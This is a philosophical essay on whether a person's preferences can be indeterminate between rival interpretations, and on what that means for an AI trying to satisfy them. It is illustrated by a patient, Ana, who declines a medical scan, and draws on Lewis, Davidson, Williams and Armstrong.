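Lewis called this a credo and gave little argument for it. The best argument is probably that we are less sure of any philosopher's list of principles than we are that people usually want one thing rather than another. Lewis admitted that his own list of six might leave out important ones. But someone who reasons this way can dismiss any counterexample. The missing constraint also has to belong to common-sense psychology, not just break the tie, and Lewis did not think common-sense psychology was precise. As Elliott points out in *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis often stressed that it leaves rare and unusual cases unsettled, because nobody needed to prepare for them.

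Ana seems closer to the thief than to the case Lewis ruled out. The Doubter disbelieves her doctor's figures, the Unconcerned woman cares strangely little about her health, and the Procrastinator neglects her own future. Each reading makes her less sensible than Lewis's principle of charity calls for, so none meets every constraint perfectly. So Lewis could accept that her attitude is indeterminate without giving up his credo.

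Realists about inner states would tell the AI to look inside Ana instead. Those who think of beliefs and desires as sentence-like representations use the terms "belief box" and "desire box" for the different jobs these representations do. If Ana's belief box contains a representation that gives the scan a 0.02 chance of helping, she is the Doubter, however well the other readings fit her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example supports these realists, because Alice could call the same bet after quite different calculations. It also shows the difficulty they face, because nothing in a brain is labelled as a belief.

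Some realists appeal to conscious experience, a view Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention but set aside. For these realists, it matters how Ana feels about turning down the scan. She might feel hopeless or indifferent. Either way, there would be a fact about how she feels, but the AI's only evidence might be what she says.

Someone could also hold that there is always a fact, even if nobody can find it out. Timothy Williamson defended a view like this about vague words in *Vagueness* (1994), where he argued that "thin" has an exact boundary whose location we can't know. Suppose "he is thin" is neither true nor false. The sentence is true if he is thin and false if he isn't, so he is neither thin nor not thin, which is a contradiction. Williamson explained our ignorance by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error. A slight change in how people use "thin" would move the boundary without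 anyone noticing, so even someone who guessed its position correctly would not know it.

An epistemicist about preferences would apply the same reasoning to "Ana doubts that the scan will help". The logical argument is hard to answer without revising classical logic or the ordinary principles about truth. But if the readings tie on everything that could make one of them correct, it is mysterious what makes the sentence true or false. The epistemicist might reply that exact ties never happen, and that some tiny difference in fit always decides which reading is correct. That is possible, but it helps the AI very little. The probabilities in the scan calculation would make sense again, because there would be a fact for them to be about, but asking questions would not change them.

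### The comparison with temperature scales

Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate and thought it harmless. In *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, he compares attributing a belief to recording a weight. If one box weighs twice as much as another, its number is twice as large whether we use pounds or kilograms. We use the numbers to keep track of how the weights are related; they aren't in the boxes themselves. Similarly, he thinks, we use our own sentences to keep track of other people's states of mind, and different sentences can record the same state.

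This lets him distinguish indeterminacy from underdetermination. A theory is underdetermined if an *incompatible* theory fits all the same evidence. On his view, rival interpretations are compatible, just as 32°F and 0°C both give the freezing point of water. He would say that there is a fact about Ana's attitude, and that the Doubter and the Unconcerned woman are equally correct descriptions of it.

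The comparison with temperature scales doesn't fit the woman who calls emeralds "blue" very well. Davidson thought we could choose either interpretation of her words as long as we kept to it. But her remark "that emerald is blue" is true on one interpretation and false on the other, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whereas converting a temperature from one scale to another never turns a true report into a false one.

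The philosopher Tim Crane objected to Davidson's comparison with measurement because 2.2 pounds and one kilogram are the same weight, whereas believing there is no beer here and wanting some beer are different states. Rogonyan (2016), in *Measuring the Mental*, defends Davidson by replying that Crane describes two states, while the comparison is about two descriptions of one state. This answers Crane's example but doesn't help with Ana, because the dispute is over whether the readings of her describe one state or two.

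Davidson's comparison with temperature scales works for an AI that only has to predict Ana's choices about tests, but it doesn't work for one that has to act on her preferences. If a gardener asks for a greenhouse to stay above 0 degrees Centigrade and an engineer enters 32 degrees Fahrenheit, the heater comes on at exactly the same moments. If we describe Ana as the Unconcerned woman instead of the Doubter, we still make the same predictions about which tests she accepts, but an AI that tries to give her what she would choose if she knew the facts will no longer book the scan.

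Lewis used the same comparison without drawing Davidson's conclusion. Elliott traces Lewis's version to a 1977 letter to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In it, we use beliefs and desires to label a person's states according to their causes and effects, much as we use numbers to label temperatures. This explains what the labels are for, but it doesn't show that two sets of labels that fit equally well must label the same thing.

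### A test for the difference

An engineer doesn't have to settle this dispute before she starts work. She can find out whether any evidence separates the readings, in five steps:

1. State what the readings disagree about, and check that a change of scale would not remove the disagreement.
2. List the evidence that could separate them: choices the person has not yet faced, questions she could answer, changes in what she knows, and facts about her brain.
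3. Before collecting any of it, write down what each reading predicts.
4. If a prediction fails, find the smallest change that would rescue the reading, work out what else the changed reading predicts, and test that too.
5. Compare the repairs. If one reading needs fewer or less far-fetched repairs than its rivals, the preference was only underdetermined. If the repairs stay level after a serious search, treat the preference as indeterminate for the time being.

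The fourth step matters most. An interpreter can reconcile almost any reading with almost any single result by adding one excuse. But an excuse is a claim about the person, and it usually has implications beyond that result.

Suppose Ana's doctor makes her three further offers. First, he goes through the figures until she agrees that the scan's chance of helping is 0.2, and then offers the scan again. Second, he offers a quick test with the same chance of helping and the same dread, whose benefit would come this evening. Third, he offers an injection, with a dread of 50, that is certain to give her the same benefit within minutes.

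| Offer | Doubter | Unconcerned | Procrastinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, once she believes the figures | Accepts (20 against 5) | Declines (2 against 5) | Declines (2 against 5) |
| Quick test, benefit this evening | Declines (2 against 5) | Declines (2 against 5) | Accepts (20 against 5) |
| Injection, certain benefit now | Accepts (100 against 50) | Declines (10 against 50) | Accepts (100 against 50) |

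If Ana declines the scan and the quick test but takes the injection, each reading conflicts with exactly one piece of evidence. The Doubter reading still fits if she agreed with the figures without believing them, the Unconcerned reading if she took the injection to please the doctor, and the Procrastinator reading if she treats even this evening as the distant future.

All three excuses can be tested. We could offer to sell Ana a bet that pays £100 today if the same scan helps another patient who has the same chance of benefiting. She should pay at most about £2 if she doesn't believe the figures, and up to about £20 if she does. If she was pleasing the doctor, she should refuse the injection when someone she has no wish to please offers it. If she treats this evening as the distant future, she should take £20 now over £150 tonight. A real woman would probably fail at least one of these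 tests, and the reading that relied on that excuse would then fit her less well than the others. In the case we stipulated, there are always new excuses, and none counts against its reading more than the others do.

Ana's answers to the three offers may also mean that the list of readings is too short. She might value good health at 100, but at only 10 if she owes it to a medical test. On that reading she declines both tests and takes the injection, so all three answers fit without an excuse. Whether we may use this reading depends on whether owing one's health to a test makes the outcome different, which is the problem Broome raised about Maurice. If we allow that distinction, the new reading breaks the tie; otherwise the other three readings remain tied. Ana's attitude can therefore be indeterminate under one set of constraints and determinate under another, so anyone who reports a tie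 should say which constraints they used.

Facts about other people may count as evidence too. In his postscripts, Lewis considers a defective pocket calculator. One of its internal states malfunctions, but the same state stores a certain number in every other calculator of that model, so it stores that number in the defective one too. Lewis thought we should interpret people the same way, by the scheme that best fits their kind. On this view, if Ana refuses tests because of a brain state that works as doubt in nearly everyone else, she is a Doubter, even if the state works oddly in her. Lewis conceded that it may be unclear which group counts as a person's kind, which could create further indeterminacy.

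The test can't prove that a preference is indeterminate, because someone may later think of new evidence to look for, such as the answer to a question nobody had asked. A mathematical result can sometimes show that more evidence of a certain kind wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, for instance, fits a person's whole policy, so no further observation of her behaviour could separate it from the original pair. But even if no evidence could separate two readings, an epistemicist would say that one of them was true. To conclude that there is no fact about which is true, we also need a view about what having a desire consists in, such as interpretationism.

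### Preferences that form when someone asks

So far the test assumes that asking Ana about her preferences doesn't change them. Psychologists have good evidence that this is often false. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), gave 173 students pairs of bets with similar expected values. In a typical pair from their studies, one bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students chose between the bets in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

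Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear once people had a reason to think carefully, but it persisted in their own experiment in 1979. When students chose the safer bet, they priced the other one higher 56 per cent of the time with nothing at stake and 70 per cent of the time with real money.

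These reversals have at least two possible explanations. People's choices may be circular, or people may choose consistently but name prices that don't match their choices. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular choices. Nearly two-thirds came from people pricing the long shot too high, judged by their own choices between that bet and cash. The question had looked open, but the earlier evidence had only underdetermined it, and a new kind of choice largely answered it. The experiment doesn't settle why we should trust the choices rather than the prices.

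*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, many explained the choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. In 2010, Hall, Johansson and colleagues reported a similar experiment in which shoppers tasted jams and smelled teas. The shoppers noticed no more than about a third of the swaps. In a later study with faces, Johansson's group found that people went on to favour the faces they wrongly believed they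 had picked.

These results, which psychologists call choice blindness, should make us cautious about people's accounts of their own reasons. They don't show that the participants had no preferences. Someone may mildly prefer one face and then forget which it was, and the stakes were low.

A preference that is unstable or newly formed need not be indeterminate. A student may choose one bet over another but name a higher price for the one she rejected. A single interpretation can fit both responses, namely that she pays more attention to the chance of winning when she chooses and more to the size of the prize when she names a price. Similarly, if asking someone about jam gives her a preference she didn't have before, it may be determinate that she had none before the question and has one now. Indeterminacy requires at least two admissible interpretations that disagree about her at the same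 time. Reversals can lead to that if nothing decides whether a person's choices or her prices show what she wants, but a reversal alone doesn't establish it.

Recent work on AI is mostly about preferences that change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue from a broad review of earlier research that AI systems help to form the preferences they are supposed to satisfy, and that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. They want alignment to govern this influence over time. They model preferences as quantities that evolve, and so assume that a person has definite preferences at each moment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates three problems in specifying a target: deciding what it should be, finding out what people in fact want, and coping with a target that moves. He uses "performative target shift" for cases where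 an AI's actions change the preferences by which people later judge it. Indeterminacy doesn't fit neatly into any of these three problems, because it could affect one person at one moment, after we had decided to aim at her preferences and before any AI had influenced her.

Asking about a preference can change it, which matters for the test. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain, which is also when an AI is most likely to ask. If it asks Ana whether she distrusts the scan, she may start to distrust it. The AI should therefore rely first on what she did before it asked anything, and later ask the same question in different words, some weeks apart. If her answers depend on the wording, the AI should not report the latest one as something she wanted all along.

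## How to narrow the set of admissible interpretations

Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal turns any reading of Ana into one in which she wants the opposite and always picks what she wants least. In the reversed Doubter reading, she values the benefit of a test at −100 and enjoys the dread. She turns down the scan because she prefers it to staying at home. If the AI books the scan, the Doubter gains 15 and the reversed Doubter loses 15.

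A preference is *determinate* if every admissible interpretation attributes it to the person. If the reversed interpretations are admissible, Ana has no determinate strict preferences, because whenever she prefers x to y on one interpretation, she prefers y to x on its reversal. The interpretations can agree only on where she is indifferent, so an AI that looked for agreement among them would find no reason to keep her alive, let alone to book a scan.

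We have to exclude some interpretations before deciding what to do about the rest. Williams describes interpretation as a series of filters. We start with every possible assignment of beliefs and desires to a person, discard those that fail the first test, apply the next test to what is left, and count whatever passes every test as correct. The stronger a filter is, the more it assumes about what people ought to want.

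### Coherence

The weakest filter requires a person's preferences to be consistent and her choices to be the ones that, given her beliefs, best get her what she wants. Philosophers call the second requirement means-end rationality. It excludes the reversed readings, on which Ana takes the worse option every time. It doesn't restrict what she wants, so it allows a reading on which she wants to be ill and acts sensibly to become ill.

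Davidson thought interpretation was impossible without some such requirement. *Expressing Evaluations* (1984) argues that we can attribute beliefs and desires only where we find a roughly rational pattern, and that the less rational someone is, the less precisely we can describe how she goes wrong. Consistency also helps his interpreter, who starts from a speaker's preferences among sentences, to decode an unknown language. A consistent speaker can't prefer both a sentence and its negation to a trivial truth such as "it will rain or it won't". The interpreter can look for a way of combining sentences that respects this pattern, and so find the speaker's expression for "not both". He can then define "and", "or" and "not" from it, before he knows what any sentence is about.

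As Williams and Lewis both formulate it, the filter requires only that the chosen option be *at least as good* as the alternatives by the person's own standards. An interpretation on which Ana values everything at 0 therefore passes whatever she chooses, because all her options tie. If we admit it, she has no determinate strict preferences, since on that interpretation she has no strict preferences at all. To exclude it, we need to add that a person who reliably chooses one thing over another usually wants it more. This is plausible for medical tests, but less so for which sock she puts on first.

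Demanding perfect coherence also rules out every reading on which a person has a bias, including the one on which Ana procrastinates against her own wishes. As Elliott explains, Lewis thought that under common-sense psychology people need only be near enough to rational, with plenty of room for error. Such a standard rules out a woman who always picks the worst option but allows for one who puts off medical tests. Lewis gave no exact threshold, and common-sense psychology probably doesn't contain one.

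### Charity about beliefs and values

Coherent people can still have absurd beliefs and appalling desires. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) shows that many interpretations that attribute such beliefs and desires can fit the same person. Lewis called two possible worlds equivalent if the person would have the same evidence and behave in the same way in both. In his simplified model, whether an interpretation fits her depends only on the total probability it gives to each group of equivalent worlds and on the group's average desirability. We can therefore change the probabilities and desirabilities of individual worlds within a group without affecting the fit, as long as the group's total probability and average desirability stay the same.

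Suppose one group contains two worlds. In the first, strangers Ana will never hear about live well, and in the second they suffer terribly. On a sensible reading, she gives the first world nine-tenths of the group's probability and a value of 10, and the second one-tenth and a value of −10, so the group averages 8. If we swap the two worlds' probabilities and values, the average is still 8, but now she expects the strangers to suffer and is glad of it. The average is also 8 if we keep her original probabilities but value the good lives at 0 and the suffering at 80.

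None of Ana's own choices would reveal the difference. It could still matter for an AI acting for her, because the AI might affect people she will never hear about. Lewis admitted that he had simplified drastically, and he only conjectured that the result would hold in a fuller model.

A principle of charity about belief excludes the reading on which Ana expects the worst. In Lewis's version, an interpreter should credit her with beliefs that are reasonable for someone who has lived her life, including mistaken ones if other people have deceived her. The principle counts against the Doubter, who is told 0.2 and believes 0.02, unless doctors have misled her before. It assumes standards of good evidence, which most people who are sceptical about value still accept. But it does not exclude the reading on which she has sensible beliefs and values the strangers' suffering at 80.

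In *Expressing Evaluations*, Davidson extends charity to desires. An interpreter must match the other person's values with his own, though only "in enough to give point to our differences". Davidson thought this requirement was part of the concept of desire, not just a policy, because we can find out what someone's desires are about only by identifying what causes them and assuming that those things affect her much as they affect us. The requirement excludes readings on which Ana delights in suffering, as well as Armstrong and Mindermann's rational pair, on which all she wants is to perform exactly the actions she performs. The Doubter, the Unconcerned woman and the Procrastinator all remain admissible, since each of them wants to be healthy and we can understand someone who wants it less than we do.

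Davidson's argument is less convincing for desires than for beliefs. If rain regularly causes a man to hold a sentence true, we have good reason to think the sentence is about rain and that he is right. If mountains cause attitudes in two people, it follows at most that their attitudes are about mountains, since one may long for them while the other dreads them.

### Natural contents

Lewis's own remedy was to restrict what beliefs and desires can be about. He thought there was an objective difference between natural properties, which mark real similarities between things, and gerrymandered ones. An interpreter should prefer the more natural properties. In his example, the interpreter should attribute to someone a desire for long life, rather than a desire for long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case for life lasting an even number of weeks.

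The preference for natural contents works as a default. Lewis illustrates this with Saul Kripke's puzzle about a man who seems to be adding but might intend to "quadd", which matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 above some limit. If nothing the man has done or thought favours either intention, he intends to add. To intend to quadd, he would have to do something that made addition fit him worse, such as resolving to quadd to tease philosophers.

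This helps with two readings of Ana. On the first, she wants strangers to live well if she will hear about them and to suffer if she won't. That condition is arbitrary in the same way as the one about Mondays, and nothing she does supports it. On the second, she values good health at 100, but at only 10 if she owes it to a medical test. This reading also has an extra condition, but the simpler readings may fit her answers to the doctor's three further offers badly enough to make this one preferable.

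Favoring natural contents can't by itself exclude the reversed readings, because illness is about as natural a property as health. Nor can it exclude the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a desire for a saucer of mud, wanted for no further reason. Mud and saucers are ordinary things, and the desire seems unintelligible only because there is nothing good about having a saucer of mud. Lewis would have appealed to the rest of his principle of charity, which concerns what it is reasonable to want. A moral nihilist can accept the part about natural properties more easily, because it requires an objective distinction between properties but no objective values.

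### Reasons and feelings

Williams makes what is reasonable to want part of interpretation itself. On his 2020 theory, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best rationalises how she is disposed to act, given her evidence. By "rationalise" he means maximising the reasons she has for her beliefs and actions, including moral reasons, and not only making them coherent. This excludes the desire for a saucer of mud. It also limits how strong her preferences can be. For example, Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white, but it would be unreasonable for that preference to be as strong as his preference for sitting in a warm room over being tortured to death.

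The earlier filters left open how strongly Ana wants the benefit, and the Unconcerned reading gets this wrong if most people in her position have reason to value it at about 100. But the other two readings also make her unreasonable, in different ways. To choose among the three, we need to know how much unreasonable belief is as bad as a given amount of unreasonable indifference. Williams suggests putting coherence first and reasonableness second, perhaps with some trade-offs, but this doesn't settle how to compare different kinds of unreasonableness. An interpreter who counts bad beliefs as worse than weak desires will tend to favour the Unconcerned reading, so his AI won't book the scan, while one who counts weak desires as worse may favour the Doubter reading and have his AI book it.

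The theory also depends on there being facts about how much better one outcome is than another. Williams points out that if the facts about value only rank outcomes, an interpreter can't use them to work out how strong a reasonable person's desires are.

Williams found a further problem with the two men he had imagined, one who hates nearly everything and one who enjoys nearly everything. If they have had the same evidence and make the same choices, a theory that maximises reasons assigns them the same reasonable desires, so it is wrong about at least one of them. In a review of Williams's book, the philosopher Adam Pautz had suggested that pleasant and unpleasant experiences give a person reasons to desire things, much as seeing something gives her a reason to believe it is there. On that view, the two men have reasons for different desires because they feel differently.

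Williams agrees that feelings should count but rejects this account of how. Someone may wince at honest criticism of her work and still want it. Her wincing gives her no reason to want it less, and she would do better to relax. So Williams proposes that feelings and desires should match. If believing that something is so gives a person a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, she should have a desire or aversion of the same strength towards it for its own sake. This requirement doesn't settle which should change when the two don't match. A man who enjoys other people's suffering, for example, should stop enjoying it, and has no reason to start wanting it. Since Williams treats this matching as part of coherence, it takes priority over whether the desires are reasonable, so his view attributes the stronger desires to the man who enjoys everything.

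Suppose Ana learns that she is well. If her relief is about twenty times as strong as her dread of the scan, we should credit her with a desire worth about 100, which counts against the Unconcerned reading. If it is only twice as strong, we should credit her with one worth about 10, which counts against the Doubter and Procrastinator readings. Neither result separates those two readings, because the Doubter and the Procrastinator both value the benefit at 100. Relief of either strength counts heavily against the reversed readings, on which the news should upset her.

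An AI would have to estimate these feelings from what she says and how her body reacts. Williams also has to assume that the strength of feelings can be compared between people. His examples show that feelings track desires only loosely. A campaigner who has spent years fighting climate change may feel angrier when somebody jumps a queue than she does about the climate. Williams treats this as a failure of rationality, partly due to our limited emotional range. An interpreter who measured her desires by her anger would badly misjudge what she wants, so feelings can only be one source of evidence.

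### A dilemma for the nihilist

The moral nihilist adopted the actual-preference target to avoid building in values. But weak filters seem to leave too many interpretations, and strong ones seem to require standards for what is reasonable to want, which look like the objective values she denies.

The dilemma is less serious than it looks for the most bizarre readings, because two filters work against them without assuming that anything is worth wanting. Means-end rationality excludes the reversed readings, and favoring natural contents counts heavily against a reading on which a woman wants unseen strangers to suffer. The dilemma is much more serious for the three ordinary readings of Ana. If an interpreter rejects the Unconcerned reading because a sensible woman would value her health more, his AI will book the scan, just as it would if he had programmed it to value her health.

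One reply is that the filters are part of the meaning of "desire". If common-sense psychology defines desire, as Lewis held, part of the definition is that desires lead people towards what they want. A state that reliably led someone away from health would then be an aversion to health. Elliott reports that Lewis didn't think people had to be able to state these principles, only to recognise them, once explained, as something they had believed all along. Lewis also insisted in a letter that common-sense psychology's distinction between more and less rational people is descriptive. The nihilist can use the distinction without endorsing it, just as an anthropologist can use a society's rules of etiquette to classify behaviour without endorsing the rules.

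This is a good defence of means-end rationality and of some charity. But common-sense psychology is vague, and it is hard to believe that the meaning of "desire" determines how much a woman must care about her health before we stop calling her unconcerned about it.

The nihilist could instead adopt the filters as conventions, saying that, for the purposes of this AI, a person's preferences are whatever certain published rules assign to that person. She would then make no claim about what is really reasonable. But under a different set of rules, the AI could have sent Ana for a scan that she won't get under this one. It would therefore be misleading to say that the AI is simply following Ana's wishes, and it matters who writes the rules.

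### The norms people already use

Stuart Armstrong proposes taking the rules from the people concerned. In the online post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he returns to Alice, whose call at poker might show that she wants money or that she wants to please Bob. Armstrong says we could easily find out which by seeing how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards, but only because we already assume a great deal about how human beings work. Another agent could want to please Bob and still behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We don't take this agent seriously because it doesn't fit our model of a human being.

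Armstrong describes learning values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People's models of one another are very similar. People often agree, for example, about who is angry and that drink impairs judgement. So he thinks we could extract the normative assumptions people already make and give them to the AI, without having to work out the right ones from first principles.

A commenter on the post objected that this makes the problem no easier. To find out which norms Alice's friends use when they interpret her, the AI has to interpret her friends. If behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants, it can't settle what standards that person uses to interpret others either. The commenter also raised the possibility that the friends are mistaken. If they think Alice wants one thing but would conclude, after thinking longer, that she wants another, an AI that copies their present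 judgement will misinterpret her.

In his reply, Armstrong agrees that extracting the norms is no easier than extracting the preferences, but he doesn't think either task is insoluble. He would look inside the brain, where people build models of situations and label some outcomes as better than others, and assume that these labels correspond to what the person wants. The commenter answers that we would still have to decide which labels reflect the person's own preferences. When Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain presumably contains a model of Bob in which outcomes are labeled good or bad from his point of view, and those labels are not her preferences.

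The objection succeeds against anyone who hopes to derive Alice's norms from raw behaviour or brain activity without assuming anything. It is less of a problem for an engineer who, as a human being, already uses many of these norms. She can write down that drunk people misjudge risks and ask others whether they agree, relying on her ordinary understanding of their answers. This would exclude the reversed readings and many others. It would not narrow the interpretations of Ana much, because people who agree about drunkenness still disagree about whether a woman who puts off medical tests is making a mistake or living as she likes.

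### Purified preferences in economics

Economists face the same choice when they try to measure how well off people are. If someone's choices are inconsistent, an economist can't infer her preferences directly from them. Many behavioural economists therefore try to identify her errors, remove their effects, and treat what remains as her real preferences. Critics and defenders call this *preference purification*.

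Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method of this kind for medical decisions in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). Suppose a patient is indifferent between living with a chronic illness and having an operation that gives her an even chance of full health or death. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, standard theory puts life with the illness at 0.5. But people often weigh losses from their present position more heavily than gains, by a factor of 2.25 on one well-known estimate. If this patient does, her indifference means that the possible gain, 1 − *u*, equals 2.25 times the possible loss, *u*, and so *u* is about 0.31. (The full method also corrects for the way people distort probabilities.)

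An adviser who used the corrected number would recommend riskier operations. The correction is right only if the extra weight the patient puts on losses is an error. If she minds losing what she has more than she would enjoy gaining something else, the extra weight is part of what she wants, and the correction removes one of her preferences. The adviser can't tell from her indifference alone whether the extra weight is an error or a preference.

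Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. The method assumes that this inner agent has consistent preferences, but psychology gives no reason to think she does. For example, a diner may choose cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. Economists tend to assume that with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, she would want the same thing wherever it was placed. But she might reason perfectly well and still find cake more appealing when she sees it first.

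This is a strong objection to assuming that consistent preferences lie underneath every inconsistent choice, but it doesn't show that people never make mistakes. If the diner picks up a cake because somebody mislabelled it as fruit, we can call this a mistake without imagining a rational agent inside her, because she would call it one herself once she read the right label.

### When to call Ana a procrastinator

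Calling Ana a procrastinator means that she puts off tests against her own wishes. Coherence can supply some of the evidence for this. The Procrastinator sees a test differently when it is still a month away, because the dread is then also in the future and its weight shrinks to a tenth too. The doctor could check for this difference by offering to book the scan for next month and letting her cancel on the day.

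| Reading | A month ahead | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Doubter | Declines (2 against 5) | Would decline (2 against 5) |
| Unconcerned | Declines (2 against 5) | Would decline (2 against 5) |
| Procrastinator | Books (2 against 0.5) | Cancels (2 against 5) |

If Ana keeps booking scans and cancelling them, the Procrastinator reading fits much better than the other two, and we can tell this without deciding how much she ought to value her health. But this pattern doesn't show that cancelling is the mistake. Perhaps she books on a conscientious impulse and judges better on the day.

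We would need some sign of whether Ana stands by booking her medical test or cancelling it. She might leave a deposit that she loses if she cancels, ask a friend to drive her to the hospital, or wish afterwards that she had gone, and never make similar efforts to stop herself booking. Her behaviour in the rest of her life matters too, because, as Davidson argues, we can judge particular acts misguided only if enough of a person's behaviour makes sense. If Ana saves money, keeps her other appointments and puts up with present discomfort for later benefits, her conduct over medical tests looks like a lapse. If she neglects her future in everything and never tries to do otherwise, we could call this a fault only by appealing to what people ought to care about, a standard the nihilist has given up.

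In the case we stipulated, the three readings still fit equally well, so an AI isn't justified in treating her refusal as a lapse and overruling it. But it can't rule out a lapse either, so it has to keep all three readings.

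## How to check whether the disagreement changes the decision

The AI has to choose between the three remaining readings of Ana only if they would lead it to do different things. To check, it can list what it could do for her and work out how good each option would be on each reading. It uses the desires that the reading attributes to her, but its own probability estimates and its own way of choosing instead of hers. If the same option is best on every reading, the disagreement doesn't change the decision.

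### Why the same predictions can lead to different help

In the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares rival accounts of a person to rival theories in physics. He imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, so their relative probability never changes. This does no harm, because both theories make the same predictions.

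Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but Armstrong points out that an AI could act very differently depending on which preferences it maximised. A comment on the post gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. One AI might conclude that he doesn't want the coffee and drinks it only because of some limitation, so it helps him give it up. Another might notice that on heroin he would be happy and act as if he wanted it, and conclude that he is wrong not to try it. Each AI can predict his behaviour correctly, because each combines its account of his desires with a suitable account of his errors.

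Another comment adds that someone who cared about angels might act differently if she believed the angel theory. So in physics as in psychology, two theories with the same predictions are interchangeable for anyone whose aims don't depend on what the theories disagree about. But an AI that aims to satisfy Ana's desires can't treat the readings of her as interchangeable, because they disagree about her desires.

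### Ana's options

Suppose the hospital finds a gentler way to do the scan, which lowers Ana's dread of it from 5 to 3. The doctor also offers her a home test with a 0.12 chance of helping and a dread of 1.4. She declines both, as all three readings predict, because ten times the chance of helping is less than the dread for both the scan (2 versus 3) and the home test (1.2 versus 1.4).

The table lists the value of each option to her, using the AI's own estimates. The AI gives future benefits their full weight because it treats the Procrastinator's neglect of the future as a fault in her planner.

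| Option | Doubter | Unconcerned | Procrastinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan (chance 0.2, dread 3) | 17 | −1 | 17 |
| Home test (chance 0.12, dread 1.4) | 10.6 | −0.2 | 10.6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the scan, the AI multiplies the value of the benefit by 0.2 and subtracts 3, which gives 17 if the benefit is worth 100 to her and −1 if it is worth 10. The scan is best and doing nothing is worst on the Doubter and Procrastinator readings. The order is reversed on the Unconcerned reading. If the Procrastinator's neglect of the future were part of what she wants, the Procrastinator column would match the Unconcerned column.

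The AI can predict Ana's choices from the product of 10 alone, which all three readings share. But when it helps her, it replaces her beliefs about the chances and her weight on the future with its own. It then needs to know how much she values the benefit, and her choices don't determine that.

For some tests the disagreement makes no difference. A test with a 0.2 chance of helping is worth booking on the Unconcerned reading if its dread is below 2, and on the other two readings if its dread is below 20. Such a test is therefore worth booking on all three readings if its dread is 1, and on none if its dread is 25. Ana accepts such a test when its dread is below 2, so the readings differ only on tests she would turn down. The AI can book any test she would accept without deciding which reading is right.

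### Doing what she would choose

The AI could avoid the problem by aiming instead to do whatever Ana would choose. That target is determinate, because she would decline both tests on every reading, so the AI does nothing. The target of satisfying her desires is indeterminate here, because the scan satisfies them best on two readings and doing nothing does on the third.

But an AI that does what Ana would choose will copy her mistakes. Suppose she is about to buy a ticket for a train that the AI knows is cancelled. The AI would buy the ticket, even though on every reading she wants to reach her sister's house, and she could get there by bus. People want a knowledgeable assistant largely because it can use what it knows to get them what they want, and an AI with this target wouldn't do that. It would also do nothing about the scan even if we knew for certain that Ana was the Doubter and was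 missing a benefit because of a false belief.

We could change the target to what she would choose if she knew the facts. This works for the train, because the AI can tell her, but not for the scan, because the readings may still differ on whether she believes her doctor's explanation. If she declines again, her choice is informed under the Unconcerned reading but not under the Doubter reading.

A different reason to follow people's choices is that they have the authority to decide. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, points out that citizens voting strategically might unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them like least. The result is legitimate because the citizens have that authority, even though it doesn't show whom they prefer. Someone who thinks Ana has similar authority over her own medical care could tell the AI to follow her choices. This is sensible,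 but it gives up the actual-preference target for these decisions.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin mainly discusses the Pareto principle, which economists use widely. It holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. He objected that people can prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, which he called *spurious unanimity*. In his example, a poor country is considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens expect foreign goods and people to sweep away the old way of life, which they would be glad to lose. The others treasure the old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience because their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Everyone wants the bridge, but the two groups expect and want opposite things. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* also mentions two sides that agree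 to go to war because both are confident.

Two interpretations of a person can agree in the same way. Suppose a man has to choose between two raffle tickets. Ticket A gets him wine if it rains tomorrow and beer if it doesn't, and ticket B swaps the prizes. He takes ticket A.

| | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Value of wine and of beer | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| Chance of rain he believes in | 0.8 | 0.2 |
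| Tickets A and B, by his estimate | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Tickets A and B, if the AI puts rain at 0.9 | 9 and 1 | 1 and 9 |

The person either likes wine and expects rain, or likes beer and expects a dry day. He would take ticket A on either reading, because reversing both his tastes and his forecast leaves each ticket's expected value to him unchanged. But if the AI uses its own forecast instead of his, ticket A is best on the first reading and ticket B on the second.

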